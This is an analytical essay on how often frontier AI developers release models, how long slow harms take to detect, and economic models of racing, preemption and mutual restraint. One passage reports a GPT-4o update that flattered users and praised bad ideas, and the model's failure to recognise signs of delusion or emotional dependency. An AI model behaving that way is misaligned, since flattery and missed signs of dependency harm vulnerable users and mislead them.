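# Competition and slower AI releases: can developers wait long enough to detect harm?

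## Release intervals, detection lag and four ways to wait

Frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability, include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They test each model for some weeks or months, then release it to the public through products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. While customers use one model, the company works on the next. Much of what anyone learns about a model's effect on people comes from that use. Some harms appear at once, but others may take months to build up, such as dependence on a chatbot for company or the loss of a skill that the user has handed over to it. By then the company may be selling a newer model. Slower releases would leave more time to notice these harms, but each developer has rivals that may not slow down with it.

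The release interval is the time between a developer's consecutive public model releases. The detection lag is the time between a model's release and the recognition of a harm it causes. The observation period is the time people spend watching a model for harm before taking a further step, such as releasing its successor.

If a developer releases a new model every 8 weeks, and people recognise a harm from one model 26 weeks after its release, three successors are already out. They appeared in weeks 8, 16 and 24, and a fourth is six weeks away. The number of successors is the detection lag divided by the release interval, rounded down. The developer built all three without knowing about the fault that caused the harm, so if the fault came from a training method they share, all three probably have it. It is also hard to tell which model harmed a user who moved to each new one as it appeared,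 because that user has used four models in six months.

A developer can keep watching an old model while it ships new ones, as long as enough people still use the old model and somebody keeps counting cases of harm. But the finding would come too late to change the successors before release. To get it in time, this developer would have to lengthen its release interval from 8 weeks to at least 26, which means at most two releases a year instead of six.

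### How often the models change

Eight weeks is close to the real interval between releases. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines scores from many tests into a single measure of general capability, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and publishes it with each model's release date. Up to mid-August 2026, the table below counts each model that beat every earlier model from the same company on that index. After that, it counts the models each company put at the top of its range. OpenAI dates GPT-6 Astra to 3 September, and Playtech's *OpenAI lansează GPT-6.2 Astra și Sol* (2026) gives the date of its successor. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) and *Announcements* give the dates for the Claude Fable line. Financial Express' *Google launches Gemini 4 Argon with focus on coding* (2026) gives the date of Gemini 4 Argon, and Kavukcuoglu's *Gemini 4 Carbon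 is now available* (2026) announced Carbon on Google's blog.

| Developer | New best models and their release dates | Median interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2025: o3 (16 Apr), o3-pro (10 Jun), GPT-5 (7 Aug), GPT-5 Pro (7 Oct), GPT-5.2 Pro (11 Dec). 2026: GPT-5.3 Codex (5 Feb), GPT-5.4 Pro (5 Mar), GPT-5.5 Pro (23 Apr), GPT-6 Astra (3 Sep), GPT-6.2 Astra (17 Nov) | 58 days |
| Anthropic | 2025: Claude 3.7 Sonnet (24 Feb), Opus 4 (22 May), Opus 4.1 (5 Aug), Sonnet 4.5 (29 Sep), Opus 4.5 (24 Nov). 2026: Opus 4.6 (5 Feb), Opus 4.7 (16 Apr), Opus 4.8 (28 May), Fable 5 (9 Jun), Fable 5.1 (Sep), Fable 5.2 (9 Nov) | 63 to 70 days |
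| Google | 2025: Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (21 Jan), 2.5 Pro (31 Mar), 2.5 Pro revised (5 Jun), 3 Pro (18 Nov). 2026: 3.1 Pro (19 Feb), 3.7 Flash (13 Aug), 4 Argon (13 Oct), 4 Carbon (10 Nov) | 69 days |

Anthropic's median is a range because the company gives only the month of Fable 5.1's release. If a harm took 26 weeks to recognise, then at these medians OpenAI would have released three successors by that time, and the other two companies two each.

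This way of counting makes the intervals between releases look longer. It leaves out smaller models, as well as GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6, which scored slightly below an earlier "Pro" model (including them lowers OpenAI's median to 56 days). Goel reports in *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities* that by November Anthropic's range also included Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, and Google's *The latest AI news we announced in November 2026* (2026) lists Gemini 4 Neon and Hydrogen as well as Carbon. If one counts every new or revised model that Epoch AI scored between January 2025 and mid-August 2026, except open-weight models (which developers cannot recall because anyone can download and run their parameters), the medians drop to 37 days for OpenAI, 41 for Anthropic and 23 for Google.

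Some gaps were also much longer than the medians. In 2026, Google went 175 days (25 weeks) without beating its own best score. It released several smaller models in that time, so the gap was hardly a pause for observation, but a major developer can evidently go nearly half a year without a new top model and stay in business.

Epoch AI also counted the days each model spent at the top of the index. GPT-4 led for 352 days from March 2023. Between its fall in February 2024 and June 2026, 17 models led for a median of about seven weeks each, and none reached 100 days. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* describes this as the lead changing hands 17 times, which makes the race sound closer than it was. In Epoch AI's September data, which also show 17 changes, eight were one OpenAI model overtaking another, and nine moved the lead to a different company. Epoch AI warns that it counts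 any rise in the score as a change of leader, even one within the margin of error, so some of the real leads were longer.

### Why more users do not always shorten the wait

For some harms, a developer with hundreds of millions of users can reasonably hope to learn in a week what would take a year in a small clinical trial. A result from medical statistics explains why.

If n people use a model and each independently runs the same small risk p of a certain harm, the chance that none of them suffers it is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is 5 per cent when p is very nearly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. So if no case has appeared among n users, the true rate is probably below 3/n. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons who had not yet met a disastrous complication,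 provided that n is above 30. In the worked example in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, 100 patients have come through a new policy unharmed, and the true risk could still be as high as 3 per cent.

If a thousand people test an AI product without a single case of harm, the rule still allows a rate as high as 3 in 1,000, which would be 300,000 people among a hundred million users. But a sudden harm that strikes one user in 100,000 has a 95 per cent chance of appearing at least once among the first 300,000 users, and a popular product may reach that many on its first day. Somebody still has to recognise the case, which is easier when a product fails spectacularly than when one more person is unhappy.

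For slow harms, n counts only the people who have used the model long enough for the harm to appear. Eight weeks after release, a model may have a hundred million users, but for an effect that needs six months of use, n is zero and the rule sets no limit. More users can shorten the wait only if the harm depends on hours of use rather than calendar time, because the heaviest users will show it first and a large public contains more of them. After six months, having many users helps again, because a small rise in something as common as loneliness is hard to detect in a small group. Investigators still need a comparison group, however, and a public that changes models every two months makes a poor one.

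OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in May 2024, had one problem that was noticed quickly and another that took much longer. On 25 April 2025 the company shipped an update that made the model flatter its users and praise their bad ideas. Users complained almost at once, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April. The slower problem was that some people came to lean on the model emotionally, or talked themselves into delusions with its help. In early August 2025, almost fifteen months after the release, OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4o had at times failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. It released GPT-5 the same week. People still dispute how much of this harm GPT-4o caused and how much it only failed to catch. Epoch AI also lists revisions of GPT-4o from August and November 2024 and from January and March 2025, so the fifteen-month delay can't be attributed to a single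 version.

### Four waits

People who call for slower releases can mean quite different things, most of which would not reveal a harm that takes six months of ordinary use to appear.

A pre-release hold is a wait between finishing a model and offering it to the public. It suits dangers that a skilled tester can provoke. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its unreleased model Claude Mythos could find and exploit security flaws that had gone undetected in widely used software for nearly two decades. The company learned this without any harm to the public. But a 26-week hold provides 26 weeks of testing and no ordinary use, and a longer hold would only add more testing.

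In a staged release, the developer offers the model to a small group and widens access in steps. Google did this with Gemini 4 Carbon, giving it to a limited group of cyber defenders on 28 October 2026 and to the public on 10 November, according to Newsbricks' *Google Launches Gemini 4Carbon With Advanced AI Capabilities* (2026). Thirteen days of use by security specialists can improve the safeguards against hacking, but can hardly show how the model affects a lonely teenager after months of use. Anthropic instead sells the same model to everyone as Fable, with strict safeguards, and to vetted organisations as Mythos, with looser ones, so the public is exposed to Fable from the first day.

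A staged release could reveal slow harms if the first stage were long and made up of ordinary people. If 10,000 of them used a model for 26 weeks without a recognisable case, the developer could estimate that a harm that takes six months to appear affects fewer than about 3 in 10,000 users. This would be close to a clinical trial, and the developer would have to keep the model from everyone else until it ended.

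Under a minimum interval between public releases, the developer releases a model to everybody and then holds back its successor. This kind of wait most dependably produces long public exposure, because a very large number of people use the same model for the whole interval. But the public bears the harm while it builds up, and the only benefit is catching it before the next model repeats it. The interval also doesn't limit how much more advanced the next model is. If a developer trains continuously and releases twice a year, each release will be a bigger advance, and six months of experience with the old model may be less useful for predicting how the new one behaves.

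Last, a developer can wait before using a new model to build the next one. Axios reports that Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the company's internal code, so this is now a practical question. A flaw in a model that writes code for its successor can pass into the successor even if no customer has used either model. Waiting gives the developer's staff time to find such flaws. The public has no exposure to the model during the wait unless it is on sale, and the wait need not delay any release, since the developer can keep building with an older model.

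Any of these waits becomes a minimum observation window when an agreement or law sets a minimum length for all the developers it covers. The length of the wait matters as much as its type. Anthropic's 14-day rule and a proposed legal wait of 60 to 90 days are both much shorter than 26 weeks.

### Two claims to test

Against all such waiting stand two claims, and people often run them together.

According to the first, no developer can wait alone. Axios reports that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies have signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier", whose signatories hold that "intense competitive pressure" keeps any single laboratory from slowing down by itself. (Pacing means deliberately slowing, but not stopping, the advance of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up.) The fear is that whoever releases first gains extra market share or profit (the first-mover advantage),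 and that a rival will therefore release earlier than it would like in order to get ahead (preemption). The release figures partly support this fear. On the trend that Epoch AI measured, the best models gain 14 ECI points a year, so a developer that stood still for 26 weeks would fall about 7 points behind, slightly less than the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The figures don't show whether customers would leave over such a gap, and the petition is evidence of what insiders believe, not of what happens. OpenAI helped to shape the petition's wording, and a company that says it cannot slow down alone also has a commercial reason to want its rivals slowed.

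The second claim is that waiting only causes displacement, meaning that users move from the withheld product to a substitute such as a rival's model. Substitutes are plentiful. NDTV, citing a count by Nikkei, reports that ten Chinese companies launched 16 models in September 2026, and NDTV's own figure for the major American laboratories is 10 to 12 or more, including variants. Applied to countries, the claim is that an American slowdown would give China the lead in AI, which is also President Trump's objection. Open-weight models make the displacement claim harder to dismiss. Since January 2026 the best of them have trailed the best closed models by four months on average, according to Epoch AI, so if a developer held back a closed model for six months, a free equivalent might already have been available for two months when it was released. This assumes that the trailing developers would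 keep their pace without a leading model to learn from. American laboratories accuse Chinese ones of training their models on the outputs of American models, and if that is a large part of how the Chinese laboratories keep up, withholding a model would slow them too.

Either claim could be true without the other. A rich developer might get through a six-month wait unharmed while its users spent those months using a less careful supplier's models. A wait that badly hurt a developer's business might still protect people from a harm that its rivals' models don't cause.

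## Economic models of a firm that waits while its rival may not

The signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" believe that competition keeps any single laboratory from slowing down. Economists can use a model to test whether that belief is logical, but not whether it is true. They specify what a firm earns from releasing at each date, then work out when two such firms would release if each knew the other was making the same calculation.

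For AI, this line of work goes back to *Racing to the precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses a similar game. Safety precautions slow a firm down, so taking more of them lowers its score in the race. The firm with the highest score wins, and an unsafe winner may cause a disaster. In *Racing to the precipice*, a disaster leaves every firm with nothing. Each firm still gains by cutting its precautions a little to get ahead, which gives the others more reason to cut theirs.

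Teams in that game choose how careful to be, but not when to release. In later models, the decision is the release date, so they bear more directly on whether a developer can wait despite competition.

### A race to release first

*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) analyses two firms that start development at the same time and release one product each. Qi marks the paper as preliminary, and it has not been peer reviewed. Its arithmetic can be checked by hand, and one of its main claims fails that check.

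In Qi's worked example, a product's quality after development time t is 1 − e^(−γt). Quality starts at zero, rises quickly, then creeps towards a ceiling of 1, and γ sets the speed. The firm that releases first gets a share α of the market and keeps it, while the other gets 1 − α. If they release together, they get half each. Both firms also prefer money now to money later, at a discount rate r. A firm that releases at time t therefore earns

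e^(−rt) × (1 − e^(−γt)) × its market share.

Qi sets α = 0.7, γ = 1 and r = 0.1. The unit of time is arbitrary. If it is a year, the firms discount the future at about 10 per cent a year, and a product gets 63 per cent of the way to its ceiling in the first year.

A monopolist waits as long as quality's percentage growth rate exceeds the discount rate. The two rates are equal at t = (1/γ) ln((γ + r)/r), which is ln 11, or 2.40. By then quality has reached 0.91, and the whole market is worth 0.715 after discounting.

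Suppose two firms both plan to release at 2.40. Each would earn half of 0.715, or 0.36. But a firm that released a moment earlier would take 70 per cent of the market and earn 0.50. Its rival can see this and would plan to release a moment before that, and so on, moving the planned dates back towards the start. This process, called preemption, stops at the date when releasing first earns no more than releasing second.

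A firm that has already lost the race has nothing left to hurry for. Its best plan is to release at the monopolist's date and take its 30 per cent, which is worth 0.3 × 0.715, or about 0.21. The leader's earnings fall to the same level when

0.7 × e^(−0.1t) × (1 − e^(−t)) = 0.2146,

and the solution is t ≈ 0.38. Before that date either firm would rather be second. The product released then has a quality of 0.32, about a third of what the monopolist would ship. If the unit is a year, the race has cut 29 months of development to less than five.

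Qi assumes that a product of quality q does harm of (1 − q)², and finds the best release date for society by maximising e^(−rt)[q/2 − λ(1 − q)²] for each firm, where λ is the weight on harm. With λ = 1, that date is ln 14, or about 2.64. The monopolist therefore releases only slightly too early, and preemption accounts for about nine tenths of the gap between the date under preemption, 0.38, and society's best date. This proportion depends on the weight that Qi chose. With λ = 10, society's best date moves to 3.29 and preemption accounts for about seven tenths of the gap.

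Tan's *The Suicide Region* uses a preemption game to explain why the United States and China are speeding up their investment in AI, even though they acknowledge that the result could be a catastrophe and great uncertainty about a technology is normally a reason to delay it.

### Why only one firm should rush

Qi claims that both firms release at 0.38, but this can't be an equilibrium, which is a set of plans that no firm would gain by changing alone. If both released at 0.38, they would split the market and each earn half of 0.307, or 0.15. Either firm could earn 0.21, which is 40 per cent more, by letting the other go first and releasing at 2.40. A lemma in the same paper also rules out Qi's claim by showing that two firms will not both settle on the same release date if it is earlier than the monopolist's.

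In an appendix, Qi adds that the firms randomise "to handle the simultaneous case". He adapted his argument from a 1985 paper by Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole on the adoption of new technology. In their game, randomising decides which firm goes first, and the other then waits. With Qi's numbers, one firm would release at 0.38 and the other at 2.40, and each would earn 0.21. Qi finds the same pattern when one firm develops faster. The faster firm releases first, and the slower one waits until the date it would have chosen as a monopolist.

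In this game, one firm waits more than six times as long as its rival and earns no less, so the game does not support the claim that nobody can wait. However, the firms cannot both wait, although each would earn 0.36 if they did.

The public benefits less from one firm's waiting than that firm does. Between times 0.38 and 2.40 the only product on the market is the underdeveloped one, and it keeps 70 per cent of the users afterwards. The game therefore weakens the claim that a lone developer would lose too much by waiting, but gives some support to the claim about displacement. Even so, one firm's waiting raises social welfare on Qi's own measure from −0.59, when both firms rush, to roughly zero, compared with 0.71 at best. Qi's mistake therefore makes the damage from the race look about twice as large as it should.

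The mistake also affects Qi's evidence. He predicts that releases will cluster, and his most striking confirmation is from November 2025, when xAI, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all released models between the 12th and the 24th. But if one firm rushes and the other waits, the game predicts a long gap between their releases. The cluster must have some other explanation, perhaps that these companies release models repeatedly and can respond to each other within weeks.

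How much money the firms lose depends on the first-mover advantage. The table applies Qi's formula to other values of α.

| Leader's market share | Leader releases at | Follower releases at | Each firm earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 1.05 | 2.40 | 0.32 |
| 60% | 0.72 | 2.40 | 0.29 |
| 70% | 0.38 | 2.40 | 0.21 |
| 80% | 0.20 | 2.40 | 0.14 |
| 90% | 0.08 | 2.40 | 0.07 |

The follower does as well as the leader in every row, but at 90 per cent the race has used up most of what the market was worth to both. A company with huge bills for computing power might not survive on 0.07. Qi also allows for this possibility, since a follower that develops too slowly earns less than it could elsewhere and leaves the market.

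The model also gives the follower a 30 per cent share however late it arrives, which seems doubtful. Once the follower has reached 2.40, it could wait another half unit of time and lose only about 1 per cent of its earnings. If the unit is a year, that would allow six more months of observation. In a real market, customers who have used a rival's product for years are presumably harder to win back than customers who left last month. But the fixed share also works against the follower, because most customers stay with the leader even though its product never improves and the follower's is nearly three times as good.

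### What a lead or a promise changes

The leader rushes because the other firm is ready to release if it doesn't. If that threat weakens, the leader can wait.

The pressure to release early weakens when the rival is slower. Qi argues the opposite, that a faster firm races harder when its rival is behind, and his formula gives a release date of about 0.30 if the rival develops at half the speed. But such a rival would rather be second than first until 0.62, so the faster firm risks nothing by waiting until just before then while its product keeps improving. A developer with a real lead can therefore use part of it to wait, at least if it knows how far behind the others are.

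In this game, one firm can end the race without lowering its own payoff by making a binding promise to wait, as long as its rival believes it. Suppose one of two equal firms promised to release nothing before time 2.40. Its rival, no longer at risk of being overtaken, would wait until just before 2.40 and earn 0.50. The firm that made the promise would earn 0.21, the same as if it had made no promise.

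The rival is hard to convince because the firm could gain by breaking its promise. At time 1, for example, less than halfway through the wait, the firm could release alone and earn 0.40, nearly twice what it gets by keeping its word. If the rival suspects the firm will do this, it goes back to releasing early. The firm must also accept earning less than half as much as its rival, which may be hard to explain to investors.

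*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model. In it, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the school where two of the three authors work, the paper finds that rivals should slow down when one company convincingly commits to moving more cautiously. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) reaches a less hopeful conclusion. In its game, each laboratory chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. When one laboratory cuts back, the others slow down only partly, and depending on how the prize is divided, they may not slow down at all.

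### More firms

Qi also finds that firms release earlier when there are more of them. He assumes the first firm keeps its share α and the others split the rest equally. With α = 0.7, the leader's release date falls from 0.38 with two firms to 0.17 with three, 0.11 with four and 0.08 with five.

This result comes entirely from the way he divides the market. The leader's date depends on the ratio of its share to each follower's. With two firms the ratio is 70 to 30, or 2.3. With three it is 70 to 15, or 4.7, so coming second is much worse and the firms race harder. If the ratio stayed at 2.3 (shares of about 54, 23 and 23 per cent with three firms), the date would stay at 0.38 regardless of how many firms joined. Whether another AI developer speeds up the race therefore depends on whose customers it takes. If it takes them mainly from the leader, being first is worth less and the race may slow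 down.

Adding a third firm also makes the promise ineffective. Under Qi's division of the market, if one of three firms commits to waiting until 2.40, each of the other two must still worry that the other will move first, so the leader's date stays at 0.17.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts spending towards speed and raises the risk of catastrophe. A firm can expect to gain from reaching AGI only while the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, firms keep racing even though the expected value of reaching AGI is negative. Dziuda explains to UChicago Harris that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on risk reverses at the critical level. When there are few firms, extra resources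 may make the race safer, because firms can spend more on safety as well as on speed.

Dziuda's explanation works for a disaster that harms everyone. It is harder to apply to slow harms such as dependence on a chatbot, which fall mostly on the users of the product that causes them. A developer that stays out of that market, or enters later with a better product, does not suffer from its rival's haste.

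Gan agrees that more laboratories make each one race harder, but only if adding laboratories doesn't change the total danger at a given level of research effort. If each newcomer adds its own danger, laboratories may devote a smaller share of their computing power to research as their number grows, though total risk still rises in the cases he calculates. All of these models are theoretical, and their most important assumptions, such as how firms divide a market, are chosen rather than measured.

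### Releasing to learn, and waiting to learn from a rival

In Qi's game, a product automatically becomes safer over time, and nobody learns anything from its use. Waiting therefore means delaying release while development continues. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) presents a game in which firms learn from use by their own customers and their rival's.

The game has two periods and two firms. Each firm's product is unsafe with probability λ. A safe product earns a profit of 1 in each period if it is the only one on the market. An unsafe product causes a disaster in the period of its release, for which a firm alone on the market pays a liability L. When both firms are selling, they share the profits and the liability.

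Each firm either releases its product in the first period or waits and tests it privately. The test never flags a safe product as unsafe, and it detects an unsafe one with probability β. If a firm releases, everyone learns by the end of the period whether its product is safe, and the firm withdraws it if it isn't. Because developers use similar methods, the two products tend to be both safe or both unsafe, with correlation ρ. A firm that releases a safe product first keeps a share k > 1/2 of the market when its rival enters.

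Even a monopolist may release early in this game, because releasing the product also tests it on the public. Suppose that L = 1, both periods count equally, and the product has a 60 per cent chance of being unsafe. If the firm releases at once, it earns 1 in each period when the product is safe and loses 1 in total when it isn't, for an average of 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. If it tests first, it gives up a period of sales but avoids some of the disasters, and earns an average of 0.4 − 0.6(1 − β). Testing first is therefore more profitable only if the test catches more than two thirds of unsafe products.

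With two firms, the outcome depends on the risk, the tests and the correlation. The next table gives one firm's expected earnings in three situations, calculated from Choi and colleagues' formulas with L = 1, equal periods and k = 0.7.

| | Plain race | Fear of missing out | Holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a product is unsafe | 52% | 55% | 62% |
| Unsafe products that tests catch | all | all | 75% |
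| Correlation | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both firms release | 0.282 | 0.237 | 0.070 |
| Both firms wait | 0.302 | 0.287 | 0.054 |
| A firm releases, its rival waits | 0.333 | 0.252 | 0.026 |
| A firm waits, its rival releases | 0.231 | 0.222 | 0.114 |

These risks look unrealistically high because the liability equals only one period's profit. If a disaster cost nine times what a period of sales earns, a risk just above 10 per cent would make selling for a single period an expected loss.

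In the plain race, a firm earns more by releasing than by waiting, both when its rival waits (0.333 against 0.302) and when its rival releases (0.282 against 0.231). So both firms release, and both earn less than if they had both waited. The model assumes perfect tests, so the firms learn nothing from release that they could not have learned in private, and they release only for market share. People who say that no developer can slow down alone have this situation in mind.

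When firms release for fear of missing out, the payoffs differ only slightly from those in the plain race, but the conclusion changes. A firm does better to release if its rival releases (0.237 against 0.222) and to wait if its rival waits (0.287 against 0.252). Both firms releasing and both firms waiting are therefore equilibria, and both firms prefer the one in which they wait. A rival's release makes releasing more attractive because the two firms then share the expected loss of the first period. A firm can wait as long as it believes that its rival will, so a convincing announcement from the rival might be enough, though it would not be in the plain race. An outsider who sees two companies rushing can't easily tell which of these games they are playing, and the companies may not know either.

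Firms in the last column wait in order to learn from each other. Their products share the same flaws, so a firm can find out from its rival's release whether its own product is safe, without having to release it. If the rival releases, a firm earns 0.114 by waiting and only 0.070 by releasing too. But each firm would like the other to go first, and if both wait, each earns 0.054, less than if both had released.

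Choi and colleagues call this insufficient entry, and it is a failure from the firms' point of view, though perhaps not from the public's. With the numbers in this column, society is better off with both firms waiting once the damage from a disaster exceeds about 1.1 times what a safe product is worth to the firm and its customers in one period. A serious harm would easily exceed that threshold, so the firms' reluctance to go first would protect people.

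A rival's release is still informative when the correlation is imperfect. Suppose a product has a 55 per cent chance of being unsafe, tests catch nine in ten unsafe products, and the correlation is 0.5. A clean test lowers the firm's estimate of the risk to 11 per cent. The estimate then falls to 4 per cent if the rival's product proves safe, or rises to 26 per cent if it proves unsafe.

In Choi and colleagues' model with k = 0.7, a race can occur when the chance of an unsafe product is between 50 and 58 per cent, and insufficient entry can occur between 58 and 73 per cent. Above 73 per cent, neither firm releases in the first period, with or without competition. These ranges assume that firms facing two equilibria settle on the better one. If they don't, races driven by the fear of missing out can also occur well into the 58 to 73 per cent range. A larger first-mover advantage makes a race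 more likely. A higher correlation also does so when tests are good, because two safe products will have to compete later.

### When a harm takes longer than the period

All of this assumes that one period of public use reveals whether a product is safe. That assumption fits GPT-4o's sudden flattery, but not users' emotional dependence, which OpenAI took more than a year to acknowledge.

One could make the period longer than the detection lag, say 30 weeks for a harm that takes 26 to recognise. The game would remain coherent, but its quantities would change. The first-mover advantage would have to reflect 30 weeks alone on the market, which is probably worth more than a head start of a few weeks. The second period would matter less, because developers replace their best models every eight to ten weeks and few customers would still be using the original product. A firm would benefit from the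 finding mainly in its later products.

If the period stays shorter than the detection lag, incentives change because a firm with an unsafe product can sell it through the whole first period as if it were safe. At a risk of 55 per cent, a firm alone on the market previously expected to lose 0.10 in that period. Now it collects 1 for certain and faces a later liability of 1 with a probability of 55 per cent, so its expected gain is 0.45. The gain would be larger if the firm discounted the later liability, or if nobody ever traced the harm to its product. A monopolist or two firms acting together would want to release at once, so removing competition would not make firms wait, although competition may add to the hurry.

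The benefit of waiting also shrinks. Suppose one period of public use exposes only a fifth of unsafe products. If a rival's product causes no visible harm in that period, the chance that it is unsafe falls only from 55 per cent to 49 per cent. Private tests of the same length would reveal little more, since fewer people take part in them. A firm that waits one period therefore loses that period's sales and learns very little.

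Choi and colleagues also assume that a firm can withdraw an unsafe product and so prevent any further damage. They note that if it can't, the information from an early release loses its value to that firm. A developer that releases an open-weight model is in this position. Its rivals can still learn from what happens, so they may have a better reason to wait than the developer does.

To detect a slow harm, a firm that waits would have to watch its rival's customers for at least as long as the harm takes to appear. If the rival replaces its model every eight weeks, few of those customers will use any one model long enough for the harm to appear. How much the firm can learn by waiting therefore depends partly on how often its rival releases models, which the firm does not control.

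## Economic models of common waiting rules and mutual restraint

In Qi's game, both firms would earn more if both waited, but neither can count on the other to wait. Both might wait if each expected the other to retaliate against an early release, or if a regulator forced them to. Researchers modelled both possibilities in 2026. Their results depend heavily on how much of each other's work the firms can see and on exactly what a rule requires.

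### Restraint without a regulator

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask when two profit-seeking firms would hold each other back. Each firm continuously chooses how fast to advance its capability, from zero (a pause) to one (full speed). A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and public preparedness, rises at a fixed rate g, where g is between zero and one. There is no danger while the more capable firm, the leader, stays at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster may strike at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard, or chance of disaster per unit of time, depends only on how far the leader is above the threshold. At full speed, a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate β.

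If both firms race instead of both keeping to the threshold, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β), but they run the hazard λ. When λ is smaller than that gain, racing pays better and no promise of restraint can last. A leader whose rival races regardless faces a different choice. The rival's progress costs it the same either way, so by slowing to the threshold's speed it gives up (1 − g)α. If λ is larger than that, the leader would rather slow down for a while even against a rival that never does. At hazards in between, racing and restraint are both equilibria. (If the hazard rises with distance from the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh replace λ with the constant hazard that would make racing equally profitable.)

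Suppose a firm's own progress adds 20 per cent a year to its profits, its rival's progress takes away 15 per cent, the threshold rises at half of full speed, and firms discount the future at 10 per cent a year. The two critical hazards are then 2.5 and 10 per cent a year. At a hazard of 5 per cent, mutual restraint is worth 13.3 years of current profits to each firm, and a race is worth 10. Both firms prefer restraint, but each will still race if it expects the other to. Nobody knows how the real hazard compares with these values.

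In the equilibrium with restraint, a firm that is behind races to catch up. The leader may race a little further before it stops to let its rival draw level. Both then pause until the threshold reaches them, and afterwards advance with it. If either breaks away, the other races after it. The arrangement fails if the leader is already far above the threshold. The leader then keeps racing, because the pause would be long, and during it profits would stop growing while the danger continued.

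In this model, greater danger makes restraint easier to sustain. Faster safety research also helps, because firms give up less by waiting for it. If the threshold in the example rose at 80 per cent of full speed, the critical hazards would fall to 1 and 4 per cent a year.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion about danger. In its model, two players decide when to deploy artificial general intelligence, and a disaster harms both equally, whoever causes it. A player comparing going first with going second subtracts the same expected loss from both options, so the loss cancels out however large it is. Tan calls the conditions in which players deploy even though they expect to lose by it the "suicide region", and finds that this region grows as the disaster gets worse. To remedy this, Tan proposes making the player that deploys liable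 for the damage to both, or sharing the prize so that the player who comes second loses less.

The cancellation depends on assuming that the rival will press ahead anyway. Under that assumption, Fudenberg and Koh's model gives the same result as Tan's, provided the firms start level. If one slows down, the other becomes the leader and the danger is unchanged. Fudenberg and Koh reach a more hopeful result because firms in their model can respond to a rival's restraint by holding back too. Neither model can show whether real developers would do so.

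In the preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) consider two states that either race towards superintelligence, with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, or pause. Depending on how bad a loss of control would be and how far apart the states are, both pause, both race, or either outcome is stable. For some values of these, the leader pauses and the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a laggard that is catching up is harmless because only the leader creates danger. For slow harms, it seems more realistic to worry about the laggard too, because a less capable chatbot can also make its users dependent on it.

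Slow harms also weaken the motive for mutual restraint. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the firms hold back because a disaster would end the profits of both. A harm limited to one product's users gives a rival no such reason, except perhaps the fear that a scandal would bring lawsuits or bans across the whole industry.

### Hidden models and doubted warnings

A firm can retaliate only once it knows that its rival has started racing, and developers use their models internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh model this delay as a lag, with each firm seeing its rival's progress only when the model goes on sale. A firm that secretly races during the lag builds a lead, which it keeps even if its rival then races too. Restraint fails at any lag if the hazard is below the lower critical level, and can hold at any lag if the hazard is above the higher one. Between the two levels, restraint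 holds only up to a maximum lag.

With the example's numbers and a constant hazard above the threshold, the maximum lag is 4.7 years at a hazard of 5 per cent a year, 11 months at 3 per cent and two months at 2.6 per cent. These lags seem long compared with the few weeks or months for which developers hold finished models, but the longest would shrink from 4.7 years to less than six months if everything in the example, including the discounting, happened ten times as fast.

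If developers may keep a model secret during a required pre-release hold, the hold lengthens the lag and could undermine restraint that had worked without it. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could solve this problem by committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance by letting an outside evaluator such as METR, which tests AI models, work inside the company.

A developer may also want its rivals to slow down because it has found a danger that they have missed. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, explains why they might not believe it. In the model, two developers each have a private warning system and decide whether to undertake a costly safety project and whether to show each other their evidence. A developer can profit from a warning that makes its rival pause, so the rival has reason to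 suspect exaggeration. If one developer in ten had real evidence of danger and half of the others claimed to have some, only 18 per cent of warnings would be genuine.

In the model, laboratories fear falling behind, so they wait for too high a level of risk before acting. Even compelling warnings then fail to produce a joint response. A laboratory that discloses evidence selectively to make a warning sound more severe can also damage trust in whatever it shares. Warnings are most credible when rivals are close to verifying the evidence for themselves.

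Rivals would find a slow harm especially hard to verify, because the developer that notices it first relies on months of its own users' conversations, which rivals cannot see. To check among its own users, a rival might have to keep one model in use for just as long. An auditor with access to several companies' records could perhaps check faster.

### Does a required wait make products worse?

A regulator could remove the need for firms to trust each other. Qi uses his game to compare four policies: a required wait, a tax equal to the harm a release causes, binding commitments by both firms not to release before a certain date, and a minimum quality standard.

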